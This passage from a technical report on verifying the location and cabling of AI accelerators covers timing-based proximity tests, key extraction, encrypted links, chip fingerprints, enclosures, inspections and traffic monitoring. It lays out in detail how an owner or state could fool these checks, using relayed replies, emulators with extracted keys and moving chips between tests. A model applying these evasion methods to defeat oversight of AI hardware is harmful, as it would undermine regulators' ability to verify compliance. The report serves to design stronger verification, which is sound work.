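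The boards get the full information 10 nanoseconds later than the honest chip would, but each is 10 nanoseconds closer to its anchor, so the anchors measure the same reply times.

The general proof works the same way in three dimensions, with any number of anchors. The owner picks a sphere centred on the claimed spot, small enough that every anchor is outside it, and puts a board wherever a straight line from an anchor to the spot crosses the sphere. If a signal takes time *a* to travel from the sphere to its centre, each board passes on every message so that all the boards receive it exactly 2*a* after it first reached the sphere. This never requires a signal faster than light, because no two boards are farther apart than the sphere's diameter. Every board then runs a perfect copy of the honest chip's program with a delay of *a*, which it makes up by being closer to its own anchor.

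The owner needs at most one board per anchor to cheat. This holds for any protocol, however much computing power the anchors have, even if the protocol uses cryptography that the boards cannot break.

Kavuri and colleagues explain that colluding devices must be inside a limited region around the verifiers, or their replies would arrive too late. Anchors in a hall could therefore still show that some of the owner's devices are in or near it, but not that any of them is an accelerator, which is what the regulator wants to find out.

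Chandran and colleagues found an exception, the bounded storage model, in which the colluding devices can store only part of the data that reaches them. In the simplest case, one anchor sends a very long random string and another sends a short key, timed to arrive together at the claimed spot. The key determines which parts of the string the reply depends on, so a device at that spot can pick them out as they arrive without storing the rest. A device closer to the first anchor receives the string before the key and can't store enough of it. A device on the other side gets the key early, but the string reaches it too late for a reply to get back in time.

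*Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) notes that the security proofs also assumed that a cheater cannot compute joint functions of the messages it receives. For accelerators, the assumption of limited storage is the larger problem. An anchor would have to send more than 100 gigabytes to overwhelm a board with that much memory. This would take only about 0.1 seconds over a link that carries 900 gigabytes per second, but the owner could defeat the test by adding memory.

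*Secure Distance Bounding Verification using Physical-Channel Properties* (Ahmadi and Safavi-Naini, 2013) uses the same exception for a single verifier without a precise clock, which judges distance by how much noise has corrupted a signal. If there is no limit on what an accomplice near the verifier can forward, it can defeat any method that does not measure time by relaying everything to the distant device and back. The paper's protocol stops this attack as long as the accomplice does not have the distant device's key, so it would not help against an owner who has extracted the key.

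Quantum versions of these timing tests send particles that nobody can copy. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2014) proved that cheats can defeat these tests too if they share enough entangled particles in advance. Kavuri and colleagues therefore assumed a limit on that entanglement in their experiment, which had verifiers 195 metres apart. The protocol in *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (Behera and Goyal, 2026) withstands any finite amount of entanglement, but only in an idealised model where time is continuous.

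Chandran and colleagues mention another defence, giving each device tamper-proof hardware that holds a secret and that nobody can clone. The verifier would then be relying on device keys again, and security would depend on how many of them a cheat would have to extract.

### How many keys a cheat needs

If the session bits stay in sealed circuits, two intact chips that certify they are close together are close, up to the slack. Any false link must then have at least one end whose key the owner has extracted. If the bits leave those circuits, the owner may be able to fake links without extracting any keys.

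Suppose an owner has declared 10,000 accelerators in one hall but secretly moved 500 of them to a second site. The number of keys the owner needs depends on which links the verifier's rule requires.

If a rule requires each chip only to be near the next one in a chain, the owner can split the chain between two sites by extracting one chip's key. In a chain of five chips, A to E, the owner moves D and E to the second site and extracts C's key. An emulator with that key beside B makes the link from B to C pass, and another beside D does the same for the link from C to D. The links from A to B and from D to E are real, so the whole chain looks unbroken. With 10,000 chips, the owner still needs only one key to move the last 500 in the chain. Without a compromised chip, the owner would have to lay a trail of intact chips between the sites, which would take about 5,000 chips if the limit per link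 were 10 metres and the sites were 50 kilometres apart.

If every chip has to be near a single anchor in the hall, the owner can hide 500 missing chips either by extracting all their keys and emulating them in the hall, or by extracting only the anchor's key. If there are 20 anchors and every chip must be near all of them, the second method requires 20 anchor keys.

The strictest rule requires every chip to be near every other. If the owner had not extracted the key of either a missing chip or a chip in the hall, the two would have to be close together to pass the timing test, which is impossible because they are at different sites. So the owner has to extract the keys of either all 500 chips that left or all 9,500 that stayed. As long as fewer than half the chips are missing, the owner has fewer keys to extract by choosing the missing chips.

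| What the rule requires | Keys needed to hide 500 of 10,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Each chip is near the next in a chain | 1 |
| Every chip is near one anchor, whose key the owner can extract | 1 |
| Every chip is near each of 20 anchors, whose keys the owner can extract | 20 |
| Every chip is near one anchor, whose key the owner cannot extract | 500 |
| Every chip is near every other | 500 |

Ten thousand chips form about 50 million pairs, but the verifier can test pairs picked at random instead of testing them all at once. A missing chip with its key still inside then has a 95 per cent chance of being paired with a chip in the hall, in which case it fails the test. The distance limit has to be as large as the hall, since the two chips may be at opposite ends of it.

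The number of keys is a good measure of the cheat's effort only if each key takes separate work to extract. If an owner has to attack every chip physically, hiding 500 takes roughly 500 times as much work as hiding one. But if a single design flaw exposes the keys of a whole product line, or somebody copies the keys at the factory, the strictest rule gives hardly more protection than the chain.

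## What can be added to timing to resist a colluding owner?

More rounds and better timers do not help against an owner who holds a chip's device key or who rewires the chips as soon as a test ends. The verifier also needs other kinds of evidence, each of which addresses a different weakness.

### Tying the test to the data link

A run of 128 rounds lasts a few microseconds and doesn't show how the chips are cabled afterwards. Suppose accelerator A passes a test with its neighbour B. The owner then unplugs the fast cable between them and runs it from A to C, a chip in a pod that the rules require to be separate. A and B are still close together, as the test reported, but A now exchanges gradients with C.

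Encrypting the data link closes this gap if the chips create the encryption key in the same run that measures their distance. The timed bits cannot serve as the key, because the owner can read them off the cable. The chips need a key exchange, a standard method for two devices to agree on a secret over a line that others can read. Nobody appears to have published or tested this combination for accelerators, but the key exchange would fit into the two-chip version of Brands and Chaum's protocol as follows.

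1. Each chip draws a temporary secret, computes a matching public key and sends that public key to the other chip.
2. The answering chip includes both public keys in its commitment.
3. The chips run the fast phase, and each adds the two public keys to what it signs.
4. Each chip combines its own temporary secret with the other's public key, which gives both the same shared secret. They hash it together with the challenges and replies to get the link key.
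5. If the longest round-trip time is below the threshold, the timing chip loads the key into the encryption circuit of the data link. Otherwise it discards the key, and the link stays closed.

C does not have the link key, so it cannot read what A sends. The link key has to stay in circuits that firmware cannot access, or the owner could copy it from B to C. An owner who has extracted B's device key can run the whole procedure on an emulator and give the link key to any chip, so the binding works only while the device keys stay secret.

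The fifth step also stops the owner from benefiting from added delay. In the earlier example, the owner hid a link between two pods by delaying the test by 10 microseconds. If the chips open a fast link only after a fast reply, the same delay leaves the pods without a usable fast link, and the verifier can conclude that every working fast link is short. Two pods in neighbouring racks would still pass, so the chips also need a list of permitted partners. The ordinary network, which does not enforce the rule, could still carry averaged gradients.

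The flexHEG procedure for forming a cluster provides such a list. A timed run would fit just before the guarantee processors exchange session keys. Petrie and Aarne give each sender one session key for all its receivers, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. The link key from each timed run could encrypt the session key sent to that receiver. With shared keys, an owner who breaks into one receiver can read or forge the traffic of every chip that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their past traffic with their private keys, which would expose forgeries but not eavesdropping.

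Switches that compute on the data they forward would need to join the cluster as flexHEG nodes too, since they have to decrypt it.

### Checking again at random times

A link key works just as well over a long fibre, so it does not keep the chips in place. The key should therefore expire, and the chips should repeat the timed run to get a new one. If the chips store the key only in memory that loses its contents without power, unplugging a chip also destroys the key.

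A fixed schedule would let the owner move a chip between two tests and bring it back in time. If tests come at random times, ten minutes apart on average, a chip that is away for half an hour escapes detection about 5 per cent of the time, and one that is away for an hour about 0.25 per cent. At 110 nanoseconds per round, a run lasts 14 microseconds, so even one run a minute would use the link less than a millionth of the time. The main burden is investigating tests that fail when nobody has cheated.

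### How far encrypted GPU links have come

Nvidia's confidential computing mode encrypts a GPU's data and lets a remote party verify its state through attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that on Hopper, the H100's generation, the multi-GPU mode encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves the faster NVLink connections and their switches unencrypted for performance reasons.

The newer Blackwell generation does encrypt NVLink. Petrie and Aarne had estimated that doing so on an H100 would take roughly 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compared the speed of the same work with confidential mode on and off, on a server with eight B200s. With the mode on, answering users' requests was 1 to 3 per cent slower on a well-configured system, and 30 to 40 per cent slower with unsuitable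 software settings. Training on all eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower, because the GPUs exchange so much data. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing firm. They measured speed on only one server and did not test whether the encryption withstands an attack.

A remote verifier cannot tell from encryption alone which chips are connected. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines a server in which the host's software divides Blackwell B300 GPUs into groups. A customer can verify that confidential mode is on and that the links are working, but the attestation evidence does not yet cover the routing tables that determine where traffic goes, or the program that configures the switches.

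Nvidia also disables the GPU's fine-grained event timers in confidential mode, because attackers could use them to infer secrets, according to Asad and Grunseid. They used the global timer instead, which is too coarse for a test within a rack. A proximity test would therefore need its own timing circuit, isolated from the programs that the restriction guards against.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

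No timing test can expose an emulator with an extracted key, but a test of the chip's physical peculiarities might. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a web page can tell apart otherwise indistinguishable devices by small manufacturing variations in their GPUs. Tee and Happel adapted the idea to recognise AI chips.

Their program makes the GPU's small processors race to add one to a shared counter. The value each processor reads shows when it got its turn, and the order differs from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint. Changing the seed, a number that determines which thread runs in each race and how long it waits first, changes the fingerprint. The verifier would record fingerprints for many seeds before the chips are sold, then later send one of those seeds and compare the result with the recorded fingerprint.

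Tee and Happel ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 rented H200 GPUs, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100.

These results are promising, but the sample is small. Even if single-run accuracy stayed at 98.8 per cent, testing 10,000 chips once each would misidentify about 120. Tee and Happel expect larger numbers of GPUs to require more runs per chip. They have not yet shown that fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and temperature changes, or that an owner cannot simulate a chip's fingerprint. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that breaking one would not be enough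 to defeat the test.

The fingerprint also cannot be part of the timed exchange, because it takes 2.9 seconds, about 100 million times as long as a 26-nanosecond round. If the verifier reads it separately, the owner can use an emulator in the rack to answer the timed challenges and forward the seed to the real chip abroad. Even if that chip were on the opposite side of the Earth, the round trip at the speed of light would add only 0.13 seconds to the 2.9. Alpay and Alpay argue that their latency map prevents this attack for rented GPUs, but the machine that answers the network test need not be next to the GPU that supplies the map.

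Deriving the reply bits from a fingerprint computed before the fast phase does not work either, because the distant chip could compute the fingerprint and send the bits to the emulator in time. The fingerprint would have to come from a circuit whose physical variations determine each reply within nanoseconds. Nobody appears to have built such a circuit into an accelerator's link.

A slow fingerprint still makes cheating harder, because the missing chip has to stay online and answer every new seed. An owner can no longer extract a key, sell the chip and let an emulator answer forever, and a buyer who takes the chip offline exposes the sale. But an owner who has only moved the chip to a second site can keep answering, and at one test an hour would lose less than 0.1% of the chip's working time.

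### Relying on someone else's building

If the owner of the chips rents space in a data centre, the data centre's operator can vouch for where they are. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this Data Center Execution Assurance. It combines a signature from the processor's maker with one from the data centre.

The design protects a confidential virtual machine, a rented computer-within-a-computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host cannot read it. The stricter of its two versions works as follows.

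1. The operator installs a TPM security chip in each server and certifies its key.
2. When the server starts, the processor records the host's software in the TPM.
3. The host creates a second signing key that works only while the recorded software matches an approved version. The TPM signs a statement that links this key to the server.
4. The virtual machine includes a hash of the second key in its own attestation report, which the processor's maker backs.
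5. The remote verifier checks that both sets of evidence are genuine, recent and consistent.

These steps counter what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack. The attacker runs the virtual machine on a computer they control, forwards questions meant for the TPM to an honest cloud server, and presents the two answers as coming from one place. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and formally proved that the design resists an attacker who controls all the host's software. They found the TPM's overhead low enough to repeat the check regularly.

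The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues justify this by arguing that the damage to a cloud provider's reputation would outweigh anything it could gain from a physical attack. They also point out that a device built for less than $1,000 and inserted between a processor and its memory has been enough to extract attestation keys, so it matters who can open the server.

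The design is useful for two accelerators only when their owner and the data centre's operator are different parties and do not collude. But many of the largest AI companies and governments operate their own buildings. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an outside authority could certify such sites instead, using tamper-evident enclosures and records of intrusions. The design would also have to cover the GPUs, since the prototype attests only the processor and its virtual machine.

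### A timing device the verifier owns

The verifier could also supply the timing chip. An inspector would install in each rack a small sealed device with its own clock, random number generator and signing key. The device would time the replies of every accelerator in the rack and sign the results. With one device for every 72 accelerators, a site with 10,000 accelerators would need about 140 devices.

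The owner could then no longer slow the clock that times the replies, or hide many missing chips by extracting a single anchor's key.

Unlike the attacker in ProximiTEE's design, the owner could open the device or move it together with the whole rack. The device would therefore need an enclosure that reveals tampering, and a separate check of its position against a landmark or another device.

The owner would also worry that a rival's device inside the rack might steal model weights. A separate timing wire would keep the device away from the data traffic, and the owner could read each signed report before forwarding it. Neither precaution rules out a hidden radio, so the owner would want to inspect the device as well.

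### Enclosures

An enclosure protects a device key from physical extraction, which the timing test cannot detect. Petrie and Aarne distinguish *tamper-evident* enclosures, which show an inspector that someone has opened them, from *tamper-responsive* ones. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a conductive mesh in its walls, and erases the keys or disables the chip when the mesh breaks. In a hybrid design, the chip calculates its key from electrical properties of the wall. Opening the wall changes those properties, which destroys the key without a battery.

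A proximity test needs the keys to stay secret between inspections, so a seal that reveals tampering afterwards may be enough. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator frequently send a signal that all is well, so inspectors can investigate any that stop sending it. The repeated timing tests could serve as this signal.

Commercial enclosures exist, but for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne counted four products, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard. An accelerator is harder to enclose because its heat has to pass through the enclosure wall, and a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Enclosing a whole tray or rack is simpler, but then one failed chip may force someone to open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is unknown.

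### Isolation and inspection

Peris-Lopez and colleagues list several defences against relays, including distance bounding, and state that only isolation protects against all three classic frauds (distance, mafia and terrorist fraud). Isolation means putting the answering device somewhere it can exchange signals only with the checker, as when a cash machine takes a bank card fully inside. A distant device then cannot reply itself or help a nearby accomplice to reply.

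Isolating a pod solves the timing problem with fingerprints. If inspectors cut the pod's outside connections before giving its chips a seed, no distant chip can compute the answers for them. If they gave the seed first, the owner could collect the answers before the cut. The chips can all run the 2.9-second program at once, so the pod would be offline for less than a minute. Inspectors would also have to search for hidden radios and spare fibres. Isolation does not expose an emulator with an extracted key, because the emulator needs no outside help. Nobody appears to have tested isolation combined with fingerprints.

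Inspectors can open a random sample of servers instead of all of them. If 500 of 10,000 slots contain emulators, checking 59 randomly chosen slots finds at least one with 95 per cent probability. If only 50 slots do, they would need to check about 580. The owner must not know in advance which slots will be checked, and the inspectors should confirm that each chip can do real work, since an emulator could sit inside an accelerator's empty casing.

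### Watching the traffic instead

Some researchers would avoid relying on any chip that both sides have to trust. Two rival states may never agree on a security chip, because each would suspect the other of hiding a flaw in its design or manufacture. A possible alternative is to tap a cluster's outside connections, as Cankaya and colleagues propose.

In such a system, passive optical splitters copy the light from each outside fibre. Both sides can inspect a splitter because it contains no processor. The verifier's device sends out only hashes of the traffic, and the owner receives a copy of its output to check that nothing else leaks. When the verifier later demands the original data for a random stretch of traffic, a secured computer on site repeats the calculations and checks that they account for what the cluster sent.

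Monitoring network traffic at a perimeter around the chips provides evidence about what the chips are doing and whether a pod is isolated, which are the claims hardest to verify by timing. It does not depend on device keys, so the owner gains nothing by extracting them. But it gives only indirect evidence of where a particular chip is, and inspectors still have to find every cable and guard the equipment. Training is also hard to monitor unless the perimeter encloses the whole cluster, because the volume of gradients is so large.

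A check that needs no keys could be added to timing. The verifier fills an accelerator's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. An emulator without that much memory nearby would fail, but the owner could install cheaper memory to pass.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent layers of verification: network taps, security features in the chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. It concludes that states could probably get around the taps, chip features and sensors until research improves them, while the layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation.

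### Which combinations suit which cheat

A cautious cheat gives up if the risk of being caught is too high, so the verifier can rely on random checks that are cheap and hard to predict. From most to least useful against such a cheat, the options are:

1. A verifier-owned timing device in each rack, tests at random times and surprise inspections of random slots. The cheat has to extract a key for every missing chip and still risks an inspector opening the wrong slot.
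2. Timing between the owner's chips, with tamper-evident enclosures and the same inspections. This needs less foreign equipment, but one undetected break-in at an anchor could hide many chips.
3. Timing combined with an independent data-centre operator's certificate. This is cheap and needs few inspections, but fails if the operator colludes.
4. Timing with device keys alone. Once the cheat has extracted the keys, the emulators pass every test and nobody looks inside.

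Encrypted links would strengthen the first three options if the rules also restrict which chips may exchange data.

A determined state has laboratories that can extract keys and probably open enclosures unnoticed, and it can order a domestic data-centre operator to cooperate. The ranking therefore changes:

1. Permanent traffic monitoring under guard, with each side using its own processors, plus visits in which inspectors isolate pods and read fingerprints. This relies on neither device keys nor the operator's honesty.
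2. The isolation visits alone. They can expose missing chips, but the state could move chips between visits.
3. Verifier-owned timing devices in guarded enclosures. They force the state to extract a key for each missing chip, which may be cheap if one flaw exposes a whole product line.
4. Timing that depends on the state's own chips, or on a certificate from an operator it controls. This gives little protection.

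Even the first option covers only the sites the state has declared, so the verifier would need intelligence work to find hidden ones. A state could also openly expel the inspectors. For that case, Petrie and Aarne propose a tamper-responsive enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator, for example by discharging capacitors into it. This would work only if the state could not defeat the enclosure first.
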